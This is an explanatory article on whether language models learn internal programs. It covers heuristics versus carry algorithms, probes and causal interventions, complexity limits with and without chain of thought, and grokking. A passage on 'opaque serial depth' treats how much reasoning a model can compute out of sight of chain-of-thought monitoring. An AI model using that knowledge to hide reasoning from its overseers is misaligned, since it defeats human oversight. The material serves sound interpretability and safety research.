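# Do Language Models Learn Programs? The Evidence, and the Effect of Training on Written Reasoning Steps

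## What it would mean for a language model to have learned a program

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers start with random numerical settings, run the network over a very large body of text, and gradually adjust the settings so that the network gives a higher probability to the text that follows. They do not write rules of arithmetic or grammar into it. Models trained this way can add numbers, sort lists and solve school mathematics problems, but researchers disagree about what the models have learned. A correct sum might be an answer stored during training, the combined result of several rough rules, or the result of a procedure that would work on any pair of numbers.

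A latent program is a procedure that is stored in a model's weights, runs in its hidden activations, and gives the right output across a class of inputs. Nobody programmed it by hand. Training on written reasoning steps makes such programs harder to find, because a model that writes out its steps can run a procedure in its text as well as inside the network.

### How a transformer produces an answer

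Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, single digits or short groups of digits. "57 + 68 =" might be four tokens in one model and six in another. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, typically several thousand, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A large model has dozens of layers.

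In each layer, attention compares the vectors at different positions and adds to each one a weighted mix of the others, with more weight on closer matches. This moves information between positions. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention by itself ignores order, so the model also needs a code for position. Without one, attention could not distinguish 57 from 75 if each digit were a separate token.

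Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same for every input. The hidden activations are the numbers that the network computes inside its layers from each input. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to next token. Every pass has the same number of layers and serial steps, whether the network is computing a sum with two digits or two hundred.

Each forward pass produces a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer are called a chain of thought, and every later forward pass takes them as input. Developers can also train a model on reasoning traces, which are written records of the steps to an answer. Some of this training happens in post-training, the stage after the initial training on text.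 Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### Four ways to get 125

The simplest way for a language model to answer 57 + 68 is to have stored the answer. In that case, the sum appeared in the training text, and the weights now map the input to 125 without intermediate calculation. A table of all sums of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, which is small for a network with billions of weights. For numbers of up to ten digits, the table would need about 10²⁰ entries, so storage could explain reliable answers to short sums but not to long ones.

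The model might instead combine heuristics, which are partial rules that raise the odds of the right answer on some inputs. Take 57 + 68. One rule might be that a number from 55 to 59 plus a number from 65 to 69 gives something between 120 and 128. Another might be that a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 8 gives a number ending in 5. Neither rule yields the answer alone, but 125 is the only number that fits both. If each rule adds to the score of every output it allows, 125 gets the highest score.

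A collection of heuristics can add any two numbers below 100 correctly without ever working out a carry. Suppose these numbers are divided into bands of five. A rule for each pair of bands (400 in all) narrows the sum to nine consecutive numbers, and a rule for each pair of last digits (100 in all) picks out exactly one of them. Together, these rules get all 10,000 sums right. On numbers below 100, the collection arguably counts as a latent program, though an inelegant one. On 157 + 268, only the last-digit rules still apply. Whether a model has "merely" heuristics therefore depends partly on the class of inputs considered. A related term is "shortcut", which means a way to get the right answer on the training distribution that skips the steps of the intended procedure and may fail outside that distribution.

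For 57 + 68, the intended procedure is presumably the one children learn. They add the units (7 + 8 = 15), keep the 5 and carry the 1, then add the tens and the carry (5 + 6 + 1 = 12) to get 125. A network could run this procedure in its activations, with earlier layers computing the carry and later layers adding it to the tens. If the model writes its answer from left to right, it has to finish this computation before writing the first digit, because the leading digits can depend on the carry. For example, 57 + 42 is 99, but 57 + 43 is 100.

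Finally, the model could write the same procedure out digit by digit: "7 + 8 = 15, keep 5, carry 1", then "5 + 6 + 1 = 12", then "125". The carry is now written in the text, and the network has to compute only one small step at a time. A column step has 200 possible cases (ten digits by ten digits, with or without an incoming carry). A network could memorize the answers to all 200 and still add very long numbers, provided it kept track of which column it was on.

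All four give 125, so the answer alone cannot separate them. More correct answers help less than one would hope. The philosopher Saul Kripke made a version of this point in 1982 with the same two numbers, as the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) recounts. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers below 57. Everything she has done so far fits addition, but it equally fits a function that Kripke called "quus":

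$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about a speaker makes 125, and not 5, the answer to 68 + 57 that accords with what she meant by "plus". Infinitely many functions fit any finite record of her past uses of the word. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply this argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. The training data take the place of past use, and a high score on a held-out test only makes the finite record longer.

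For a network the problem is in one respect milder. Nobody has to settle what the model "means" by a plus sign; one can run it on 68 + 57 and rule out that particular quus. But a function that departs from addition at some untested point always remains. Nor does a preference for simple explanations remove the trouble entirely: Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024), in *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, note that a broad range of programs fits any given input-output pair even among programs with short descriptions. (Their "latent program" is something else, a vector that their network infers from a few examples of a task and then applies to a new input.)

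The band rules and the carry procedure raise a further problem that Kripke's example does not, because they give the same output on every sum below 100. Even checking every one of those sums could not tell them apart, so at some point one has to look inside the network.

### Tests that could separate them

**Longer or unusual inputs.** The rule for addition is the same however many digits the numbers have, so a model that has learned the carry procedure should be able to add longer numbers. Researchers use the term length generalisation for correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training. Barman and colleagues found that the models they trained on addition were near perfect up to the trained lengths, but that accuracy collapsed beyond them. They argue that if a model had learned the rule, its accuracy should decline gradually, because of limits on memory or precision, rather than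 abruptly.

That is reasonable to expect, but it doesn't necessarily follow. As they also report, success on longer sums depends strongly on how the model encodes positions and how numbers are written in the data, so a model might fail because it can't find the right digit, even if it can add. A model might also pass without having learned the program, because the new inputs may be more similar to the training data than their label suggests.

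*What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) studies transformers whose design is restricted enough that the computation they learn can be extracted as readable Python code. One such program had to report how often each symbol in a short list occurs. It scored 100% on the sampled test inputs, but when given seven copies of the symbol 4, a legal input, it returned six. The code showed that the program had counted seven correctly but could not output "7", because no training example had that answer.

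Lee and colleagues then ran another model of the same configuration on all 335,922 possible inputs and found 42 errors, about one in 8,000. A random sample can easily miss errors that rare. The first program also shows that a wrong output does not prove that the right procedure is absent, because its counting step was correct.

A model that has learned the carry procedure should compute the carry as an intermediate value, so the carry should be somewhere in its activations. To look for it, a researcher runs the model on many sums, records the activations, and labels each sum by whether the units carry. The researcher then trains a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts a given quantity from a model's activations. The probe has to do clearly better than 55% on new sums, because 55 of the 100 pairs of unit digits produce no carry and always answering "no" would be right that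 often.

But a probe can read a value that the model doesn't use. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets out three conditions for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the state can be wrong. A probe tests only the first condition. A model that ran on band rules would encode which band each of the two numbers falls in and the last digit of the answer. Together these determine the carry, so a probe might well read off a carry that the model never computed as a step. A powerful enough probe could also do the addition itself, since the digits 7 and 8 are in the input.

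Even a correct value that the model uses can contribute to a wrong answer. In another task from Lee and colleagues, a program had to list symbols by how often they occur. On one input it counted the symbol 4 correctly, but the learned weights on that count made the wrong answer rank above the right one.

**Causal interventions.** In a causal intervention, researchers change a model's activations and check whether the output changes as a hypothesis about the computation predicts. To test for the carry, they could run the model on 21 + 32, where nothing carries, and copy the activations thought to hold the carry into the run on 57 + 68. If the model uses the carry procedure, it should now output 115 instead of 125, because the units still give 5 but the tens give 5 + 6 + 0 = 11. An arbitrary wrong number would not support the hypothesis.

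The choice of donor sum matters because with 57 + 61, which also does not carry, the band rules make the same prediction. If the copied activations held the range 115 to 123, the last digit 5 would again select 115. With 21 + 32, the copied range would be 50 to 58, and the output would be 55.

Geiger and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm that it supposedly implements. Let $\tau$ translate states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and let $\omega$ translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The two match if, for every permitted intervention $i$ on the network,

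$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as making the corresponding change in the algorithm and running it. One example is a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects are alike in both pairs or different in both. No group of individual neurons corresponded to the intermediate judgement "this pair is alike", but rotating the space of activations revealed the expected algorithm.

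Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation between network and algorithm may be any function, then under mild conditions every algorithm matches every network. In their experiments the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. This is probably the most serious problem for the approach. Researchers usually respond by allowing only linear translations, such as rotations, on the assumption that networks store their variables linearly.

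Geiger and colleagues suggest judging a translation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour on inputs that weren't used to find it. That seems right, but it means that the interventions aren't enough without tests on new inputs.

**New combinations.** If a model has a column step that it can apply anywhere, it should also be able to use that step in a long multiplication, or in a word problem about 57 tickets sold on Monday and 68 on Tuesday. Barman and colleagues test something close to this. They paired each of 214 school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K with a variant that has a different story and different numbers but the same structure. The model has to state the general function behind a problem and then apply it to the variant's numbers. They also score the individual operations separately from their composition. This is sensible because a model may perform each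 operation correctly and still fail to combine them.

Success on these tests is hard to interpret for models trained on much of the public internet, because a combination that looks new to the tester may have occurred many times in training. Failure does not rule out a learned program either. A model could have a fully general procedure for addition that is so entangled with the rest of the network that no other computation can reuse its carry step.

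### What researchers take models to have learned

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, gave one well-known answer in the organization's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024). He described a language model as a "repository of vector programs". In his account, the model fetches the program that a prompt maps to and executes it on the input at hand. He summed this up as "memorize, fetch, apply".

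Chollet's *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023) gives a fuller statement. It starts from an older discovery that, in a good vector space for words, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point near "queen". Chollet argued that large models store millions of far more complex transformations of this sort. One part of a prompt works as the key to a program and another part as its input, so in "add 57 and 68" the word "add" would be the key and the numbers the input. The store is continuous, so a slightly different wording retrieves a slightly different program.

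Chollet uses "program" more loosely here than it is used in "latent program". He says he does not mean a series of symbolic statements that process data step by step, and his picture does not require the fetched program to be right on every input, so band rules for addition would qualify. He presents the picture as a mental model, not as a finding about the internals of any network. He is still committed to the claim that such a model can apply stored programs and interpolate between them, but cannot assemble a new program for a new kind of task. In a February 2024 remark that Willison quotes, he called language models "a big curve fit" that works by memorisation and interpolation.

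Other claims are about the model's internals. One view is that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a phrase from the subtitle of *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, and have no carry procedure. The opposing view is that training can produce true algorithms. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Neel Nanda and others on small networks, which suggests that algorithmic solutions gradually replace memorised ones, and that the ability to handle new inputs emerges along with the algorithm. Both views could be true of the same model, which could store the most common sums, use heuristics for most others, and run a real algorithm for a different task.

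A fourth view is that the procedure is in the written steps, and the network only carries out each one. Chollet speculates that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 works this way, with the chain of thought as a program in natural language that the language model executes.

### In the weights or on the page

These debates conflate whether training produced a general procedure with whether the model carries out that procedure internally or in the text it writes. A model that reliably adds fifty-digit numbers when it writes out every column, but fails when it has to answer immediately, has learned a procedure by any ordinary standard. That doesn't mean it has a latent program for addition, because the carries only had to exist in the text.

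The division is not perfectly clean. Some mechanism in the weights has to produce the right next step, look up the right pair of digits, and stop at the end, and that mechanism may itself be a latent program, though a smaller one than addition. The written steps can also understate what a model computes internally. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to answer after their written reasoning was cut short. The results indicate that models often work out intermediate or final answers in their hidden states in addition to the steps they write, although the effect was weaker on harder problems and was partly due to memorisation.

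Researchers can also run a causal intervention on the text. Suppose the model has written "7 + 8 = 15, keep 5, carry 1", and a researcher changes "carry 1" to "carry 0" before letting it continue. If the model then writes 115, it used the written carry. If it still writes 125, either it corrected the error or its answer never depended on the written carry.

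## Theory: what one forward pass can compute and what written steps add

Whether a model has to write down its carries depends partly on how much it can compute in a single forward pass. Theorists can describe this limit fairly precisely, but their results are for idealised transformers and mostly apply as inputs become very long.

In a network with 60 layers, a value from layer 10 can affect layer 11 but not layer 9. One layer might perform 200 independent operations, because it handles all positions at once. But if each operation needs the result of the one before, and a layer can do only three of them, 60 layers can complete at most 180 of the 200.

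It is hard to tell which tasks must be done step by step. People add long numbers column by column, but a network may not need to.

### What fits into a fixed number of layers

Complexity theorists study this with circuits. A circuit is a set of simple gates connected by wires that run from the inputs to the output without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is also the time the computation takes if all gates work in parallel. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for every length n requires a family of circuits, one for each length.

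| Class | What solves the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Circuits whose depth stays constant as n grows, with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Adding two n-digit numbers |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that check whether at least k of their inputs are 1 | Deciding whether most of n bits are 1 |
| NC¹ | Circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows like log n | Simulating any machine with a fixed number of states |
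| P | An ordinary computer, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n | Solving a system of linear equations |

In the three circuit classes, the number of gates may also grow no faster than a fixed power of n. Each class contains the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰. They believe, but have not proved, that NC¹ and P are larger still.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. A counting circuit of constant depth can imitate each component of a layer, so a fixed number of layers can be imitated by a circuit of fixed depth. The main assumption is that, for an input of length n, every number inside the network has at most about log n bits, which is enough to point to any position in the input but too little for one number to hold the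 whole input. Older proofs that transformers can compute anything computable relied on infinite precision.

Their circuits are also uniform, meaning that a single procedure using little memory generates the circuit for every input length. Without uniformity, a solution could consist of an unrelated circuit for each length, which would not be a program in the usual sense.

Real models use 16- or 32-bit numbers regardless of input length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed that with such constant precision the limit drops to AC⁰. A fixed number of bits cannot hold a count up to n once n is large enough. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

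If the usual conjectures hold, such a transformer can't exactly solve arbitrary linear equations or check whether a string fits an arbitrary given grammar. But these limits are asymptotic, as Merrill and Sabharwal stress, so they don't rule out a transformer that solves every such problem up to some moderate size. They also apply only to exact solutions, so a set of heuristics could still be right most of the time on a problem far outside TC⁰.

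### What written steps add

Each token the model writes becomes input to the first layer in the next forward pass. If the model writes down a result it computed by layer 60, layer 1 can then use that result, so a chain of operations that each depend on the previous one can be as long as the text.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. Let t(n) be the number of written steps that the model may use on an input of length n, and let CoT(t(n)) be the problems it can then solve. They show that

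$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2),$$

where TIME(t(n)) contains the problems that a Turing machine solves in about t(n) steps, and the tilde allows for extra logarithmic factors. A Turing machine is an abstract computer with a finite table of rules and a tape that it reads and writes one cell at a time. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) starts from the same two bounds.

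A transformer gains little from a number of written steps proportional to log n, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where so few steps would help. If the number of steps is proportional to n, the transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

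The proof of the left half of the formula constructs a transformer that writes one token for each step of the Turing machine. Each token records what changed, including which way the machine moved along the tape. Before the next step, the transformer must retrieve the symbol in the machine's current cell. It adds up all the recorded moves to find that cell, then attends to the token from the machine's last visit there.

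There is a snag, because attention produces averages. At position i, a sum of moves x appears as x/i, so the same cell looks different from different positions. The construction solves this with layer normalisation, a standard part of a transformer that rescales a vector to a fixed length. Normalising the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) gives

$$\frac{(x,\ 1,\ -x,\ -1)}{\sqrt{2(x^2+1)}},$$

in which i has disappeared. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 exactly when they stand for the same cell.

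The construction needs attention that puts equal weight on some positions and none on the rest, and that never lets a position attend to itself. It also needs slightly more flexible normalisation than usual. A fixed power of n can be a very large number of tokens. With n = 1,000, n³ is a billion, and Merrill and Sabharwal accept that running so many forward passes is probably impractical.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result with constant precision. With T written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, roughly by writing down the value of one gate at a time. Its vectors have to grow with log n, however, and the network may differ from one input length to the next. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer of constant size can solve two tasks by writing derivations in ordinary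 mathematical notation. Such derivations are closer to what language models write than a log of tape movements is.

Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. The first, adding numbers modulo a fixed number, is easy to do in parallel, and one layer was enough for its simplest case, checking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The other three were applying a long series of shuffles to a few objects, repeatedly squaring a number, and evaluating a circuit. Theorists conjecture that all three are inherently serial. On these tasks, models that wrote out steps needed only a small number of layers to succeed, while models that didn't needed many layers or failed altogether.

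In the Turing machine construction, the latent program is only the machine's table of rules, and the text serves as its working memory.

### Shortcuts through a long process

Addition is less serial than the right-to-left carry makes it seem, because each column's effect on the carry depends only on its own two digits. If they add up to 10 or more, the column sends a carry whether or not it received one. If they add up to 8 or less, it sends none. If they add up to 9, it sends a carry only if it received one.

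In 4657 + 3345, the columns add up to 12, 9, 9 and 7, reading from the right. The units send a carry, the tens and hundreds pass it on, and the thousands stop it, becoming 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the total is 8002. Two neighbouring columns taken together also send a carry, pass one on or stop one. For example, a column that sends a carry, followed by one that passes it on, forms a block that sends a carry. A network can therefore merge columns into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on. For 64 columns, that takes six rounds instead of 64 steps.

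A circuit can add even faster by checking, for every column at once, whether some column further right produces a carry and each column in between adds up to 9. This takes a constant number of layers of AND and OR gates that can each have any number of inputs, so addition is in AC⁰.

The carry is a finite automaton with two states. Merging works for every finite automaton because each input symbol acts as a rule that turns the old state into a new one, and two such rules combine into a single rule of the same kind. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu and colleagues studied solutions of this sort, in which a shallow network can reproduce a long step-by-step process without running its steps in order. Li and colleagues report that Liu's group showed a constant number of layers is enough for modular addition.

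No constant depth is enough for every automaton at every input length, unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. But if one round of merging takes two layers, 60 layers can process an input of 2³⁰ symbols, or about a billion. Depth is therefore probably not what limits large models in practice on automata with few states.

A model could learn any of several programs for addition. Carrying column by column, merging blocks and checking every column at once all give the right sum for numbers of any length, so each would count as a latent program. Someone who looks for a running carry that moves one column further in each layer would not find one in a network that merges blocks, and might wrongly conclude that the network has only heuristics. Researchers therefore have to match the intervention to the algorithm, and they may have many algorithms to try.

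These shortcuts can be exact, so they need not fail outside the training distribution, as the word "shortcut" usually suggests. But training may not find an exact one. Suppose a network computes each carry from only the five columns to the right, and treats the carry as zero if all five add up to 9. On random long numbers, one column in ten adds up to 9, so the network would get a given carry wrong only about once in 200,000 times, but it would still fail on 99,999,999 + 1.

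### How deep real models are

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a way to measure how much serial computation a model can do between readable tokens. Their interest is in safety: if long reasoning has to pass through text, people can monitor it. They take the whole computation behind a text, mark the values that people can read, and look for the deepest stretch that lies between marked values. The depth of a stretch that computes a function f is

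$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P).$$

C is any circuit that computes f and whose gate count is at most polynomial in the network's parameter count, and P is any path through C. The size limit rules out giant lookup tables, which could otherwise replace any amount of reasoning with a shallow circuit.

Nobody knows how to find the minimum depth for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. A gate combines at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two rounds. By this count, a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output has a depth of at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

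For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the bound on a text of T tokens is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, or 11,662 at the maximum length. The length of the text contributes only 340 of that. Much of the total comes from adding up long lists of numbers inside each layer, so it isn't a count of reasoning steps. The bound limits what a model could do in sequence, but doesn't show how much of that capacity it uses.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different counting rules. They estimate the depth of a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens as

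$$L \cdot (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17).$$

The number of layers therefore matters far more than anything else. They find no open-weight reasoning model above 17,000. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in computation graph depth. If so, most of the gain in serial computation since GPT-4 has come from models writing more text.

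Ordinary post-training does not change this kind of depth. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this holds even when a model is trained to do several written steps in one forward pass. Any computation the model learns must fit into its existing layers. By contrast, feeding hidden vectors back in place of tokens makes the depth grow with the number of vectors.

A weakness of the measure is that someone has to decide what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the measure to a model that produces many tokens at once and refines them over several rounds. The bound is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if the information passed between rounds is counted as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if it is counted as readable.

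### Short programs and longer inputs

Circuits are useful for proving limits but awkward for describing what a network might be doing. In 2021, Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a small programming language for such descriptions, whose operations mirror those of a transformer. "Select" determines which positions to read from for each position, "aggregate" combines their values, and elementwise operations transform each position's value separately, as a feed-forward network does.

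To decide whether a string contains more a's than b's, a three-line RASP program selects all positions with equal weight, aggregates to get the share of a's and the share of b's, and compares the two at the last position. The program works for strings of any length.

C-RASP is a narrower version of RASP in which attention is uniform and programs produce only counts and true-or-false values. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have linked C-RASP to length generalisation. They credit Zhou and colleagues (2024) and Huang and colleagues (2025) with the underlying conjecture that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on shorter inputs will also succeed on longer ones. This is plausible because a short program that works at every length may be easier to learn than separate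 rules for each length.

Addition in the usual notation shows what could go wrong. In "57 + 68", with one token per digit and one for the plus sign, matching digits are three tokens apart. In "157 + 268" they are four apart. A rule such as "combine this digit with the one three tokens back" is short and works on all two-digit sums, but fails on longer ones. This may partly explain why Barman and colleagues found that success on longer sums depends so much on how a model encodes positions and how the numbers are written in the data.

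The conjecture is still unproven, and the theory around it is best developed for models that learn a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does. Most newer models encode positions differently.

### From what exists to what training finds

All the results so far concern what a model could do with some setting of its weights, but training might never reach that setting. The clearest example is k-parity. The input is a string of n bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones at k hidden positions is odd.

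If bits are written as +1 and −1, with −1 in place of a one, the answer is simply the product of the k hidden bits:

$$y = \prod_{j \in S} b_j,$$

where S is the hidden set of positions. A shallow transformer can represent this easily. Learning S from strings and answers alone is much harder, because near misses give no feedback. If a model has found seven of eight hidden positions and picks one wrong, its answers on random strings are right half the time, no better than a coin toss.

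Kim and Suzuki made this precise in 2024 for the case where k grows in proportion to n. They assumed that training uses only gradients, which specify how to adjust each weight, and that these gradients contain small errors that hinder learning as much as possible. Under these assumptions, no polynomial number of examples and gradient steps brings the model's error meaningfully below that of always answering 0, which is halfway between the two possible answers.

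This barrier is specific to learning by small adjustments. The examples contain enough information to find S, since each is a linear equation modulo 2 and Gaussian elimination would normally recover S from slightly more than n of them. The barrier also doesn't conflict with the one-layer network that Li and colleagues trained on parity, because every bit counted in that task and there was no hidden set to find.

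Written steps remove the barrier by breaking the search into small pieces. With n = 30 and k = 8, there are 5,852,925 possible sets of eight positions. But if the training data also give the parity of two particular hidden bits, there are only 435 candidate pairs, and the right one can be identified because it is the only pair whose parity always matches.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, ask whether a model can keep this advantage after the written steps are removed. They build on implicit chain of thought, in which training starts with written steps and gradually removes them. The standard version removes one step at a time, while their version, Log-ICoT, removes a whole level at once.

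Suppose the eight hidden bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The parities of the four pairs are 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means odd. Combining neighbouring pairs gives 1 and 0 for the two groups of four, and combining those gives 1 for all eight, which is correct because there are five ones. The curriculum has log₂ 8 = 3 stages.

| Stage | Values shown in the training sequence | What the network learns |
|---|---|---|
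| 1 | 4 pairs, 2 fours, the final answer | Layer 1 finds the two input bits behind each pair |
| 2 | 2 fours, the final answer | Layer 2 finds the two pairs behind each four |
| 3 | The final answer | Layer 3 finds the two fours behind the answer |

Zeros replace the values that each stage removes, so the sequence keeps its length. In stage 2 the pair values are no longer in the text, but layer 1 computes them in the hidden activations, where layer 2 can use them. At test time the network receives 30 bits followed by seven zeros and outputs the answer in one forward pass.

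Huang, Zhu and colleagues prove that this works with high probability for large n, given slightly more than n² fresh examples and one gradient step per stage. They also trained a four-layer network with n = 30 and k = 16. The error jumped whenever a level disappeared, then fell back to nearly zero, and the final network got all 2,000 held-out strings right. In each layer, attention was concentrated on the two correct inputs for every value.

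This proves that a network can internalize written steps and retain what it learned from them, but much of the solution is built into the network. Its feed-forward part is a fixed function that already turns the average of two bits into their parity. Fixed gates assign each layer to its level of the tree, the attention mask prevents each value from attending to its own level or above, and training rounds the weights to whole numbers after every training step. The experiment used a more standard training method on the same simplified network. The network only has to learn which values to attend to. A language model would also have to learn how to combine them, and for most tasks nobody can supply such a tidy tree. Huang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that dividing ordinary reasoning into stages is not trivial.

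The form of the written steps also matters. Computing the parity of eight bits with a tree takes three layers, whereas computing it from left to right takes seven steps in sequence. A model with few layers could learn to do the tree's steps internally as written, but it would have to reorganise the left-to-right version, and the theorem is no reason to think that it would.

### What a proof of existence leaves open

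In one sense, every transformer can be written as a program. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows that a formula of first-order logic with a "for most positions" operator can express any transformer with log-precision numbers. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues prove that a program in their dialect of RASP can exactly reproduce a network like GPT-2 if a linear operation can replace layer normalisation, but the program's size grows exponentially with the number of layers. Such a translation would exist whether the network used a lookup table, a set of heuristics or a carry procedure, so its existence doesn't show which one the network learned. Whether a short program does the same job matters more and depends on the particular weights.

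Training on answers alone may never find a short program for a task, even when one exists, as it does for k-parity. A hardness theorem for random bits doesn't establish what happens when a model trains on ordinary text, which contains many half-finished calculations and worked examples.

The theory alone cannot determine how Li and colleagues' one-layer network computes its answer. The network could be counting the ones and checking whether the count is odd, which would work at any length for which its numbers are precise enough. It could also be using a pattern that holds only at the lengths in its training data. Both methods fit into one layer, so finding out which one it uses requires examining the trained weights.

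## What small transformers learn from answers alone

Researchers can most easily find out how a network computes its answers when the network is small and has only one task. They can train a transformer with a few layers from scratch on a task whose rules they know exactly, then inspect all of its weights. In the experiments below, the training data contain problems and answers but no intermediate steps.

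### Addition on a circle

For several years the standard example was modular addition, which starts again at zero once the sum reaches a fixed number. On a clock, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible problems. The network soon got all the training problems right but few of the others, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other problems rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late generalisation "grokking".

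Nanda and colleagues then worked out the algorithm from the weights. The network places every number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle. To add two numbers whose angles are θ and φ, it computes the cosine and sine of θ + φ, using identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

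$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

It then gives each candidate answer c a score of approximately

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of frequency k. Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too large has moved 14 × 8 = 112 places around the circle, one short of a full turn, so its cosine is 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and the wrong answers that score close to the right one differ from frequency to frequency. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is 8 too large would score only about 1.4.

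The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error on unseen problems fell slightly. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others did not reduce it. This is about as strong as evidence for a latent program gets, although the program covers only 12,769 inputs. Nobody can test it on larger numbers, because each number is a single token and the network has no tokens for numbers above 112.

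They also tracked both mechanisms during training. The network first memorised the training problems. The circle computation then grew gradually, while accuracy on unseen problems stayed low. That accuracy jumped only when weight decay, a standard training method that keeps pulling all weights towards zero, removed the memorised answers. Before that, the network contained both a lookup table and a general procedure for a while, but someone testing only its answers would have found just the table.

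Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that the same task can lead to a different computation. They worked modulo 59 and compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention always gave equal weight to every position. The standard network added angles, which they called the Clock algorithm. The other network took the midpoint between the two points on the circle. That midpoint lies at half the angle of a + b, or directly opposite, and a later step doubles the angle. They called this the Pizza algorithm, because the midpoints lie inside the circle and each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices. The score for each frequency becomes

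$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor makes the network weak on numbers opposite each other on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 is the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Circles with other frequencies make up for this. The Pizza network got 32.8% of problems right with only one circle and 91.4% with three. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

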